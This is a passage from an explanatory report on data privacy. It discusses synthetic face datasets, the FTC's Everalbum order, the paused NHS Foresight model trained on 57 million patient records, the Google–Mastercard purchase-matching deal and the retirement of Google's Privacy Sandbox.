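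IDNet and SFace2 have a different weakness. Their generators learned each real person as a separate category and then generated new images for each category, so every synthetic person is based on a real one. Even so, the sets weren't especially useful, since models trained on them scored only 71.54% and 79.80% in the SteerFace comparison.

A score below 50 doesn't rule out copies of real people in a dataset, because Scaled Overlap is an average. If a set of 10,000 invented people scores 40 and the generator then adds exact copies of ten real people, the score rises to about 40.06. That change is too small to notice, but the copying could matter a great deal to those ten people. To find individual cases, researchers still have to look at the closest pairs.

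Traces of the source data can also survive in the finished recognition model. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 recognition models, each on a different synthetic set, and studied only the embeddings each model returned. A model separates strangers best in data it has already seen, which let the researchers identify the synthetic training set every time. In six of the 11 cases, they also identified a real dataset behind the generator from seven candidates. The method does not identify individuals. The Luxembourg Army funded this work and the Scaled Overlap study.

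### Synthetic records and misleading tests

Hospitals, banks and statistics offices also use synthetic data in the form of tables of invented patients or customers, which they can share in place of real records. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Theresa Stadler, Bristena Oprisanu and Carmela Troncoso compared such tables with older methods of anonymisation. They found that synthetic tables either failed to stop attackers from inferring information about people in the source data or lost much of their usefulness. The trade-off between privacy and usefulness was no better than with the older methods and harder to predict. A person with an unusual record might be protected in one synthetic table and exposed in another.

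Organisations often check a synthetic table by measuring distance to closest record. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes the simplest version, which measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one, treating each column as a dimension. A distance of zero means the generator has copied someone's record. In a common variant, the organisation keeps some real records out of training and checks that the synthetic records are no closer to the training records than to the held-out ones.

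*The DCR Delusion* (2025) compares this distance test with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and reports no clear relation between the two. Tables that looked safe by distance could be vulnerable, because one rare value can identify someone even if the rest of the synthetic record differs. For example, if only one real person in a 15-column table is a lighthouse keeper, a synthetic lighthouse keeper with a different age, income and home town is far from the real record but still shows that the person was in the data.

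The test can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where real records naturally cluster, a synthetic record will be close to some of them even if no individual influenced it much. This is the tabular version of phantom leakage. The paper also criticizes the distance test for averaging over people or looking at the closest few per cent, when a privacy test should measure the worst case.

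Differential privacy covers the worst case, and a generator trained with it can produce any number of synthetic records without weakening the guarantee. The added noise mainly hides the patterns of rare people and small groups, so the synthetic data represents them less well. DCFace and Vec2Face filter out images that look too similar, which offers no such guarantee.

For faces, the choice between protecting each photograph and protecting each person would matter a great deal. CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs per person, so an epsilon of 1 for each photograph would be an epsilon of 47 for each person. It also has only 10,575 people, far fewer than the populations behind Gboard's models, so training would have to reuse the same people's photographs constantly and would need much more noise to protect them. As with Gboard, a developer who wanted a stronger guarantee would have a reason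 to collect data from more people.

### Everalbum and the problem of consent

Whitney and Norman, one of whom had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raise a different objection. They argue that synthetic data can get around consent, the main tool US regulators have used against companies that train models on people's data without permission.

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, told customers that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC (2021), which brought a case against the company, the feature was on by default and could not be turned off, except for people in the European Union and three US states. The states were Illinois, Texas and Washington, which all had biometric privacy laws (EPIC, 2021). Everalbum also kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. According to Harvard's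 JOLT Digest, it used customers' photographs to develop face recognition technology, which it offered to buyers including governments for uses such as identity programmes and access control.

The FTC's final order, in May 2021, required Everalbum to get express consent before using face recognition on customers' photographs. The company had to delete the pictures from closed accounts, the face data of people who had not consented, and any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The law firm Skadden (2021) notes that the FTC had never before ordered a company to delete models built on wrongly acquired data. Earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep such models. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that Everalbum settled an Illinois class action over the same photographs in February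 2021.

Deletion is a stronger deterrent than a modest fine because a technology company's models may be its most valuable property. But the FTC has mostly based its deletion orders on deception, meaning that a company misled people about their data. If a developer renders its training faces from a few hundred consenting volunteers, it has made no promise to users that it could break. If it uses a generator, the FTC may be unable to trace the recognition model back through the synthetic images and the generator to the original photographs, especially if the company keeps poor records. Whitney and Norman ask what would have happened if the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose biased recognition system falsely flagged shoppers, had trained that system on synthetic faces. The FTC would have had to prove that the system was unfair, which is harder and less tested in court.

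If Everalbum had trained a generator on customers' pictures and then trained its recognition model on the generated faces, the words "in whole or in part" in the FTC's order would seem to cover both models. The difficulty would be proving that the generator was trained on those pictures. Investigators would depend on the company's own documents, because tests like the one that identified the real source in six of 11 cases are too unreliable to replace them. If Everalbum had used only rendered faces, the FTC would have lost its reason to order the model deleted, but only because the company would have left its customers' photographs out of training.

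Supporters of synthetic faces rely on that second possibility. *Beyond Real Faces* argues that synthetic sets end consent violations while keeping accuracy competitive, because no new person need be photographed. The claim about consent holds for DigiFace-1M. For generated faces it holds only for new people, because developers keep making datasets from the photographs of the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace, whom nobody asked for consent. Borsukiewicz and colleagues concede in the same review that real data is still necessary, and they call for a set gathered entirely with consent or a method that needs no real faces.

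Whitney and Norman also criticize rendering. They question how well the people whose scans underlie commercial face software understood what they were agreeing to, and they doubt that a few hundred scans can represent everyone. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which also starts from 511 scans, included only 30 Black men and even fewer people from several other groups. A developer can make such a set look diverse by varying hair and clothing, even though it is based on few faces.

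Whitney and Norman's argument is weaker as a defence of the people whom face recognition identifies. Those people are usually not in the training data, so its consent rules never gave them a say. Even if all 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace had consented, a system trained on their photos could still identify strangers in a crowd. Consent rules made such systems slower and riskier to build, which helped people under surveillance only by accident. Whitney and Norman could fairly answer that slowing these systems is useful even if it is accidental, and that the United States has few other ways of doing so.

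### Less collection, or the same product with less legal risk?

Using synthetic faces requires less collection than scraping a new set of photographs. A laboratory that downloads a generated set doesn't have to hold half a million pictures of real people. Some of those people may be recognisable in the generated set, but far fewer are exposed than in the original. Rendered faces reduce collection much further, but models trained on them are much less accurate. Developers mostly choose generated faces, which prolongs the use of photographs that the original collectors have withdrawn.

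Synthetic data can also expand what is possible, by letting developers go ahead who would otherwise have given up because of the legal risk of gathering faces. There is little sign yet that companies are doing this. *Beyond Real Faces* describes adoption in industry as limited, and the best real datasets still produce much more accurate systems. Military funding and interest in border control show that armed forces and border agencies might want the technology if that gap closes.

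A face recognition system has to use real faces once it is running, however it was trained. The EU's border system, for example, stores images of travellers and compares them with new ones taken at the gate. Training it on synthetic faces would not remove any traveller's image from that database.

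## Foresight: an NHS model trained on 57 million patient records

NHS England, which runs England's health service, lets researchers study real patient records on a platform it controls. In 2023, a team from University College London (UCL) and King's College London began a project on the platform to train a generative model called Foresight. The team trained it on the records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England.

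### Predicting the next entry in a medical history

Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word of a text. According to the team's summary in a conference programme from HDR UK (2025), a health data research charity, the team converted each record into a dated sequence of codes for diagnoses, operations and other events, and added markers for age, sex, ethnicity and the time between events. The trained model can extend a patient's history one event at a time. If it does this 1,000 times for one patient, and 80 of the simulated futures include a heart attack within a year, the patient's estimated risk is 8%.

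The records came from eight linked national datasets covering GP and hospital care, deaths, and Covid-19 tests and vaccinations between November 2018 and December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives a total of over 10 billion events, while the team's slides, *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), give about 8 billion.

Foresight uses the Llama architecture but wasn't built from Meta's trained model, although the news site DESIblitz reported that Meta's Llama 2 powers it. The team gave the parameters random starting values, according to Ellershaw, and trained them on patient records alone, so anything the model has memorised came from those records. Foresight has 243 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and training took four days on eight Nvidia chips.

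### Working on data that can't leave

Approved researchers log in to the platform, called the NHS England Secure Data Environment, to analyse the records, and they can't take copies away. Before any result leaves, NHS staff check that nobody could use it to identify a patient. They might hold back a table showing that two people in one town have a rare disease, for example. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, and NHS England states that neither company could see the data or the model.

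This differs from a secure enclave, whose hardware should stop even the operator from reading what is inside. NHS England and the researchers it approves can read the records on its platform, so patients depend on its choice of researchers, its contracts and its checks. Platforms of this kind often follow the Five Safes framework, which *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes as separate assessments of the projects, people, data, settings and outputs. The framework works well against careless or dishonest researchers but does much less to restrain the organisation that runs the platform and decides which projects are safe.

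The developers credited the platform with making the project possible. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) said access at this scale was "only made possible" through it. In the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's version of the announcement, an NHS England director called the platform "fundamental" to the work. *Foresight-SDE*, a research poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, said nobody had previously been able to combine enough computing power with enough records. The team did this by having a cluster of AI chips installed inside the environment, which already held linked national data.

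The environment exposes far less data than the older practice of sending health datasets to universities, because no university server holds a copy of the 57 million records. But the developers' own statements suggest that without the environment, no one would have trained a national model. Their earlier version of Foresight was trained on the records of 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, and the environment let them increase that number 38-fold.

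### Records gathered for Covid-19

NHS England's *Transparency notice GPES Data for Pandemic Planning and Research (COVID-19)* limits the collection of the GP records in the environment to Covid-19 purposes. In spring 2020 general practices were struggling to answer requests for data about the pandemic, and NHS Digital, since merged into NHS England, offered to collect it once for everyone. The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed the plan on 15 April 2020 through their joint IT committee.

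Besides Covid records, the dataset contains the coded GP history of every patient in England who has not opted out, and it is still growing, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025). medConfidential, which campaigns for confidentiality in health care, wrote the paper as a complaint to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

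Researchers accessed the data through the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK. The centre had an agreement with NHS England for work on heart disease and Covid-19. Its own board approved individual studies under that agreement, including Foresight, and took about a month on average.

Whether Foresight was Covid research depends on how broadly the term is defined. The team planned to test how well the model predicted hospitalisation and death in the 30 days after a Covid infection, which clearly qualifies. It also planned to test predictions of about 1,500 diseases during 2023, which it treated as indirect effects of the pandemic. By that standard, almost any study of people who lived through 2020 would qualify. The publicity in May 2025 focused on heart attacks, health inequalities and NHS planning, though it also mentioned that the project was limited to Covid-related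 research and that the researchers were exploring how to widen it.

On 29 May 2025, three weeks after the announcement, the joint IT committee emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that David Wrigley of the BMA said doctors had not known that GP data collected for Covid research was training an AI model. In a statement from RCGP (2025), Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the college, stressed that GPs are data controllers, meaning they are legally responsible for their patients' records.

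NHS England replied that the work fell under a data sharing agreement, which a GP advisory group had reviewed, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). Its reply and the doctors' complaint can both be true, because the advisory group discussed the centre's agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023, and medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the published minutes. The centre routinely listed approved studies on its website, and members of the public had helped approve Foresight, but neither step presented the project to the GPs' representatives.

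### The pause and the investigations

NHS England paused Foresight in early June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed the project. It also withdrew HDR UK's power to approve studies and sent the studies waiting to start to its independent Advisory Group for Data. medConfidential reports from the minutes that the group declined to support most of them. HDR UK then rewrote its applications. The group gave its advice and warned that anything published must flow from Covid-19 purposes, according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, which attacks a different project led by some of the same people.

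The regulator investigated Foresight after a complaint from the BMA. According to medConfidential, it decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, and found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. medConfidential is a party to the dispute and writes about HDR UK with open contempt, so its account needs checking against the findings. But the investigation report does not seem to be public, as the group points out in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

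Foresight was still on hold in the second half of 2026. HDR UK could have put it through the Advisory Group for Data, as it did with its other studies, but had not. medConfidential adds that HDR UK asked NHS England for permission to move its work to a smaller environment, apparently the one in Wales.

NHS England's statements on the pause were mostly about privacy and security. The doctors' main complaint was about what the data was being used for, and nobody had reported a leak. A platform's security doesn't determine whether a new use of the data is allowed, and describing that security at length can make the question look answered.

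### Results that nobody outside has checked

Members of the team published a preprint in August 2026. According to a passage that medConfidential quotes, before NHS England cut off their access they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, generated predictions of Covid outcomes, and begun to measure the accuracy of those predictions. They had not yet asked to take the measurements out of the environment, so the preprint contains no accuracy figures. An abstract in the October 2025 HDR UK programme had already attributed the missing results to the pause.

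medConfidential says the preprint confirms that the project "has no evidence of success". That is true of public evidence, since nobody outside the project can tell whether Foresight predicts anything better than the simple statistical model the team planned to compare it with. But it doesn't mean Foresight failed, because the accuracy figures exist inside the environment and the pause stopped the team from releasing them.

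medConfidential's stronger point is about the publicity, which came first. Two cabinet ministers praised the project in May 2025, before any result had left the environment. The announcement itself was fairly careful and said mostly what the model "could" do. It could also point to the earlier hospital version, which had published results. NHS England was less careful in its case study, where it wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". No result that outsiders could check supported that for the national model.

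Many people would accept wider use of their records if a national model saved lives, but there are no results yet, so patients can only weigh the expansion against a promised benefit.

### Opting out

Patients in England could stay out of the pandemic GP dataset by telling their GP practice not to share their records, which is one of the two main ways to object. That opt-out doesn't cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries, as ZME Science pointed out, so a patient who used it could still be in Foresight because of a hospital stay.

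The National Data Opt-Out is meant to stop the NHS from using a patient's confidential information for research and planning. NHS England didn't apply it to the pandemic data. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate in an emergency, but argues that the exception covers only pandemic work. If Foresight was not Covid research, patients who had opted out should perhaps have been left out of the training data.

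The Foresight team could remove a person's record from the model by deleting it from the training data and training again from scratch. The original training took four days. Retraining after every objection would be impractical, but the team could retrain once a year without the records of everyone who had objected that year. ZME Science's report that nobody can remove one person's record once training has finished is therefore too pessimistic for Foresight.

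### De-identified, but still personal data

NHS England replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a pseudonym, a code that links all the entries about one person. The regulator's guidance states directly that UK law treats such records as personal data, because someone could still connect them with the person. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced Foresight, he nevertheless referred to the NHS's "anonymised data". The difference matters because purpose limitation applies to personal data but not to anonymised data.

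According to medConfidential, NHS England maintains that work on these records involves no personal data, and that patients therefore have no data protection rights over it. Yew and colleagues described this legal route to more data use.

Patients could still be identified from the de-identified records. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has given birth three times. Her children's birthdays have been removed, but the dates of her maternity care remain, and the combination is almost certainly unique. A rough calculation supports this. England has about 1,600 births a day. If half of the women who gave birth on one day had another child over the next thousand days or so, only one or two of them would share any given second date. A third date would nearly always leave one woman. Anyone with access to the dataset who knew the three birthdays could then find her other diagnoses,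 as with the travel cards in Victoria.

Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, conceded that it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified from rich health data. He argued in defence that the records stay in a controlled environment. That is a good reason to think outsiders are unlikely to identify anyone, but it doesn't make the data anonymous.

### Could the model carry records out?

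NHS staff can check a table before it leaves the environment, but they can't read a model in the same way. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* explains that a model is too large to inspect and may contain some of its training data. Staff have to estimate the risk by calculation, and experts have not agreed how much risk is acceptable.

Foresight's 243 million parameters would take up about 1 gigabyte at the usual precision, while a list of 8 billion events drawn from 40,000 codes would take up about 15 gigabytes. The model therefore can't have stored every record, but it could have stored some. Long or unusual histories are the most likely to identify someone.

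A software package called SACRO-ML can help with the check. Before training, it warns researchers about settings that are likely to make a model leak. After training, it runs membership inference and related attacks on the model. A successful attack shows that the model is unsafe to release, but a model that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to others. medConfidential complained that the Foresight team had not worked out how to prove that its model contained no personal data.

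For now the question is hypothetical, because the model has to stay inside the environment with the data. It would become pressing if the NHS wanted to use Foresight for care. Either the model would have to move to hospitals, or patients' histories would have to go into the environment and predictions come out. Staff could not check each prediction by hand. At the HDR UK conference, Simon Thompson suggested limiting how many questions people can ask a model that might disclose personal data, or monitoring its answers. medConfidential would rather test models inside the environment and release only the findings, such as which patients do better on which drug. That would be safer, but it would give up the individual predictions that Foresight was built to make.

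### OpenSAFELY and two agreed extensions

OpenSAFELY, another English platform, used GP records throughout the pandemic without a dispute of this kind. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it in 2020, and it keeps researchers further from the data than the Secure Data Environment does. The records stay in the systems of the companies that supply GPs' software. Researchers write their code using made-up patients, and the platform runs it on the real records and returns summary results, so they don't need to see anyone's record. This exposes far less than sending out copies would. A public log lists every run, so outsiders can see what people have used the data for.

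By 2025 NHS England had approved 200 Covid-19 projects on the platform, which had led to more than 90 research papers, according to a patient notice from OpenSAFELY (2025). The health secretary, Wes Streeting, then issued a legal direction, with the BMA's full support, to make GP records available through the platform for research beyond Covid-19, according to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*. Since July 2025 practices on the two main GP software systems have had to take part. The extension is a pilot that ends in March 2027, and the BMA and the RCGP review every application.

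The pandemic GP dataset also got a new purpose. Pulse's *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond ‘pandemic only’ scope* first reported this in October 2025, based on a letter from medConfidential to NHS England's chief executive. Doctors' representatives worried that reusing the data without asking patients could damage trust, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The government replied that researchers would receive a patient's data only with that patient's explicit consent.

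The direction followed in February 2026. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* describes it as "a new purpose" for data that NHS England already collects. An approved study can obtain the GP records of people who agreed to share them with it. If adults can't decide for themselves, someone else can advise on what they would have wanted.

In both cases the government changed the purpose openly, by a legal act, and people outside the project had agreed to it. Doctors' representatives agreed to OpenSAFELY, though no one asked individual patients. In the consented studies the patients agreed, though the doctors had reservations. Foresight had neither kind of agreement for a general health model, and the doctors learned of the project after work had begun. Approval from the centre's board, including its public members, is weaker evidence of consent because the board belonged to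 the organisation helping to run the study.

Foresight's records and OpenSAFELY's both stayed where they were, so technical protection does not explain the difference. medConfidential itself wrote that the Foresight project could have been done safely under the agreed processes. The 2026 direction does not help the Foresight team much, because the 57 million people in its dataset never agreed to take part in a study.

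## Google, Mastercard and the Privacy Sandbox

NHS England already held the records that trained Foresight, but in advertising, different companies often hold the useful facts about a person. One may know which ads she saw, for example, while another knows what she bought. Google has tried to use such facts while exposing less of them. It paid for information about Mastercard purchases and matched it with ad clicks under encryption. It also built the Privacy Sandbox, a set of browser tools that would have replaced the cookies advertisers use to track people across the web.

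### Matching two lists without showing them

Suppose an advertising company knows that Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev saw an advertisement for a lamp shop. A card network knows that Ben spent £20 in the shop, Dev £35, Ella £50 and Farid £15. The companies want to know how many people who saw the advertisement bought something and how much they spent, but neither will show its list to the other. Some versions of private set intersection give both companies the matching names, while others give only a count and a total, here two buyers and £55.

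One common design scrambles each name twice, once with each company's secret number, and the result is the same in either order. In a small example, Ben's name becomes the number 5, the advertising company's secret is 3 and the network's is 7. To scramble a number, a company raises it to the power of its secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The advertising company turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10, and the network turns that 10 into 14. If the network goes first, it turns 5 into 17, and the advertising company turns 17 into 14. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the secret.

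The advertising company scrambles its four names and sends them to the network, which scrambles them again, shuffles them and sends them back. The shuffling stops the advertising company from telling which scrambled name belongs to whom. The network also sends its own four names, scrambled once, each with the amount that person spent, encrypted so that only the network can read it. The advertising company scrambles those names a second time and finds two that appear in both lists. It adds the encrypted amounts for those two without decrypting them, which some encryption schemes allow. The network decrypts the total and reports it as £55.

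This protects the lists, but the answer can still reveal private information. If Ben were the only match, the total would be his spending. Comparing totals with and without him would also reveal it, as with the count of smokers in Toronto. Companies therefore also need a minimum group size, added noise or a limit on repeated questions.

Yew and colleagues explain that two companies with different facts about the same people can use the same matching to line up their records, and then train a joint AI model on the combined facts.

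### Clicks and card payments

In May 2017 Google launched Store Sales Measurement, a service that shows advertisers whether people who clicked on their advertisements later bought something in a shop. Google announced that its partners gave it access to about 70% of US credit and debit cards, but it didn't name them. Mastercard's part became public in August 2018. In BusinessTech's *Google and Mastercard cut a secret ad deal to track retail sales* (2018), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, four people with knowledge of the deal described about four years of negotiations, and two who worked on it said that Google paid millions of dollars. Both companies declined to discuss the deal itself, so this account of its terms relies on anonymous sources.

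The service matched Google's records of who clicked on an advertisement with records of card purchases in shops. In the article's example, a woman who is logged in to her Google account clicks on an advertisement for red lipstick, then buys lipstick in a shop with her Mastercard within 30 days. Google includes the sale in a report that gives the advertiser overall figures but doesn't show who bought what.

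Google said its "double-blind encryption" kept each side from seeing personal information about the other's users. Mastercard said that, with merchants' permission, it shared only trends, such as sales volumes and average purchase size, and no individual transactions. That statement is hard to reconcile with matching a click to a purchase, which requires some record of each purchase. Mastercard may have meant that nobody else received those records in readable form.

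Yew and colleagues go further than the reported facts. They treat the deal as private set intersection, which fits Google's description, though Google's statement didn't name the protocol. They write that Mastercard "sold Google customer data", but both companies denied that personal data changed hands. They also argue that a platform can learn what someone buys in person, when, and for how much. Bloomberg's account supports this for shoppers as a group but doesn't show that Google could see an individual cardholder's purchases.

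Their main point still holds, because the service made a new connection between online clicks and purchases in shops. Google had already been using phone locations since 2014 to tell advertisers when someone who had clicked visited a shop, and it later let retailers upload customers' email addresses and added information from data brokers. None of these methods reliably showed whether a visitor had bought anything. One advertising agency calculated that a client's campaign earned $5.70 for every dollar spent before the card data was included, and $10.60 after. Presumably the agency was counting sales that it used to miss, rather than seeing shoppers spend more.

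The encryption exposed far less than giving Google readable card records would have, but there is no sign that Mastercard would have agreed to share readable records. The deal still expanded the use of data compared with leaving card purchases out of advertising, and most of the people affected didn't know about it. To opt out, cardholders had to find the "Web and App Activity" setting in their Google account. One of Bloomberg's sources said several people inside Google objected that there was no more obvious way to refuse.

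### From cookies to groups of browsers

A third-party cookie is an identifier that a company other than the website's owner stores in a visitor's browser. If an advertising company has code on a news site, a shoe shop and a health forum, its cookie lets it recognise the same browser on all three and build a profile. Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in 2019 to keep targeted advertising without such cookies. Chrome would do the profiling and pass on only limited information.

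Google's first method for targeting ads by interest was FLoC (Federated Learning of Cohorts). Chrome put people with similar browsing histories into a group and gave websites the group's number. In the version Google tested in 2021, each browser worked out its group with a fixed formula and, despite the name, did not train a shared model. There were about 34,000 groups, each with at least 2,000 people.

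A tracker can single out a visitor in a large group by combining her group number with other information. If her browser version, screen size and language had already narrowed her down to 10,000 people, spreading those people over 34,000 groups would often leave nobody else with her number. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that group numbers could help trackers connect visits to different sites.

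Google replaced FLoC with the Topics API, which let advertisers' code request a visitor's interests from Chrome. *A Public and Reproducible Assessment of the Topics API on Real Data* (Beugin and McDaniel, 2024) describes how it worked. Each week Chrome sorted the sites a person had visited into 469 topics and kept the top five. When an advertiser's code made a request, Chrome returned up to three topics, one for each of the last three weeks. It normally chose each topic at random from that week's top five, but 5% of the time it drew from all 469 instead. Advertisers could receive a real topic only if their code had also been on a site about that topic that the person had visited.

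The random topics were meant to let people deny an interest, but they offered little protection. If gardening is among someone's top five topics for the week, Chrome returns it with a probability of about 19% (0.95 ÷ 5). If it isn't, the probability is about 0.01% (0.05 ÷ 469). The first probability is about 1,800 times the second, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.5 for one week's answer to one site.

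Google also made the topics more revealing after advertisers complained that general ones, such as news, were of little use. Chrome began to favour topics with more advertising value, which fewer people share, over those a person visited most.

| Method | What an advertiser could learn | What hid the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party cookies | A unique identifier, the same on every site with the advertiser's code | Nothing |
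| FLoC | One group number | At least 2,000 people in each group |
| Topics | Up to three of 469 interests | A 5% chance that each topic was random |
| Blocking cross-site cookies, with no replacement | No cookie or topic that connects visits to different sites | Each site sees a separate visitor, unless a tracker uses other clues |

The last row describes real browsers. Apple (Safari), Mozilla (Firefox) and Brave all declined to adopt Topics and gave privacy as a reason, and Firefox has kept cookies separate for each site by default since 2021. Topics would have greatly improved privacy for people whose browsers accepted third-party cookies, but for people who had blocked them, it would have revealed interests that advertisers couldn't otherwise see so easily.

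### Recognising people by their interests

Google claimed that Topics made it difficult to re-identify significant numbers of people across websites. Researchers tested whether an advertiser that had recorded someone's topics on one site could pick out the same person on another.

Jha, Leonardi and Trevisan (2023), in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack*, modeled a population using real browsing records they had collected from 268 people. An attacker who gathered topics over time could correctly identify up to 15–17% of people in a pool of 1,000. The researchers judged the attack impractical because it would take several weeks. Beugin and McDaniel took a different view in an earlier paper, *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)* (2023), arguing that even a slow attack conflicts with Google's stated goals. They simulated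 250,000 people with stable interests and found that, after ten observations, more than 60% were not guaranteed to be hidden among more than ten people.

In 2024 Beugin and McDaniel used real records from 1,207 people in Germany, who had been paid to share five weeks of desktop browsing in 2018. In any week, at least 93% had a combination of five topics that was unique within the set. Nearly half kept three or more of their five topics from one week to the next. An advertiser could re-identify 2% of them (about 24 people) after one observation, 3% after two and 4% (about 48 people) after three, compared with one person by guessing.

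These percentages would probably be lower on a site with millions of visitors, because more people would have similar interests. Beugin and McDaniel also left out Chrome's restriction on which advertisers could see a topic, which makes their test harsher than real use. But they followed people for only a few weeks, and the success rate was still rising. Google's own tests used much larger private datasets and published only overall results, which can hide the people at greatest risk. One of those tests assumed that a person's top topics in different weeks were independent, which the German data contradict.

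A cookie lets an advertiser recognise nearly everyone who accepts it, so even the worst of these results is a reduction. Campaigners instead compared Topics with no tracking. In June 2024 the Austrian group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about a Chrome pop-up that invited people to turn on an "ad privacy feature". noyb argued that people who accepted had not given informed consent, because they were agreeing to let the browser track their interests for advertisers. Google defended the tools as an improvement on third-party cookies.

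### The competition authority's commitments

Rival advertising companies objected instead that Google would keep its own information about users after cutting off theirs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted binding commitments from Google in February 2022. In its decision to release Google from them, the CMA (2025) said it had originally been concerned that Google could restrict tracking by others while still tracking people itself, favour its own advertising services through Chrome, and deny users a real choice about how advertisers used their data.

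Google promised to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the privacy regulator in designing the Privacy Sandbox, and treat rivals' advertising businesses no worse than its own. It also promised to limit how its advertising businesses used personal data, but only from the day Chrome removed third-party cookies.

In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and proposed a prompt asking users whether to keep them. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt too, and in May it asked the CMA to end the commitments. All 15 organisations that answered the CMA's consultation opposed this. Some feared that Google would change its mind again, and others that it would favour itself through the Sandbox tools. The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025 because its concerns had depended on a plan that Google had abandoned, but said it could investigate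 again.

Google retired Topics and most of the other tools on the same day. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cites low adoption and the industry's view of their value as the reasons. The CMA had already found from testing that websites using the tools in place of cookies earned materially less from advertising.

### Confidentiality and power

Murphy and Shrishak, who work at Maynooth University and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, discuss the Sandbox alongside Apple's abandoned photo-matching plan. They argue that both companies passed off confidentiality as privacy. Topics hid the list of sites a person visited, but Chrome still tracked their browsing, predicted their interests and helped advertisers use the predictions. They say calling this "privacy" could reasonably be described as privacy washing.

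They trace the problem to how engineers define success. The standard requirement in secure computation is that each party learns its own result and nothing else. This treats privacy as a property of the data and ignores whether anyone should compute the result at all. The usual threat analysis also tends to treat the powerful platform as a trusted party, when people may need protection from it. In the Mastercard deal, for example, the encryption could have worked perfectly and cardholders would still not have known about the matching.

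Murphy and Shrishak's case is weaker if it implies that Topics did not benefit people. Replacing a unique identifier with a few broad interests would have made it much harder to compile a detailed history of someone's browsing. They accept that Topics reduced reliance on cookies, and that privacy techniques can prevent small intrusions that courts and regulators rarely examine.

They argue that advanced techniques need so many resources, and so much control over operating systems, browsers and app stores, that only a few large companies can use them at scale. Those companies then decide what counts as privacy and who gets the results. Gboard shows one reason size helps, since noise does less damage when more people take part. In the Sandbox, an advertising company had to enrol with Google before Chrome would let it use Topics or several of the other tools. Grib and colleagues counted 265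 enrolled organisations by early 2026. Only 50 of them used any Sandbox tool on the 10,000 leading sites in June 2025, and 41 did in January 2026.

Low use doesn't prove that cost kept smaller companies out, since cookies still worked and most companies had little reason to switch. Smaller organisations can also use some of these techniques. Yew and colleagues describe a study of workplace culture that used encrypted contributions from people at 54 museums. That study didn't require control of a browser or app store, whereas only Google could replace cookies in Chrome, the world's most popular browser.

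Google had responded to the competition charge before Murphy and Shrishak wrote. In *An update on our Privacy Sandbox commitments*, it committed to applying Chrome's changes to its own advertising products in the same way as to anyone else's. It later defended its plan for a cookie prompt, saying the approach "supports healthy competition across the industry while improving user privacy" (quoted in AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month*).

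Even with equal treatment inside Chrome, Google would have kept an advantage over other companies, because it also learns about people from search, YouTube and their accounts. Google's promise to limit its use of personal data addressed that advantage but never took effect. Murphy and Shrishak's broader complaint was that the Sandbox kept behavioural advertising going, and promising fair competition between advertisers does not resolve that complaint.

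### Cookies after the Sandbox

Chrome still lets people turn off third-party cookies in its settings, but Google no longer plans to remove them or to show everyone a prompt about them. The UK privacy regulator was unenthusiastic when Google first decided to keep the cookies, according to AdExchanger. Google also retired a tool that would have hidden visitors' IP addresses from trackers in Chrome's Incognito mode. Trackers can use those addresses to help recognise people who refuse cookies.

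In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a notice from Chrome's engineers, Xiao (2025) explained that Topics was no longer needed because advertisers could still use cookies to target people by interest. The share of page loads using Topics fell from about 13% in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026. Google continued removing the other tools through the summer, and its *Chrome 153* (2026) listed several more removals in September.

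Grib and colleagues found that outside companies still set ordinary third-party cookies, which the Privacy Sandbox was meant to replace, on 70% to 75% of leading sites where the study's crawler had accepted tracking. On up to half of the sites, companies also set partitioned cookies, a surviving Sandbox tool that keeps a separate copy of a cookie for each website so that a company can't use it to follow someone between sites.

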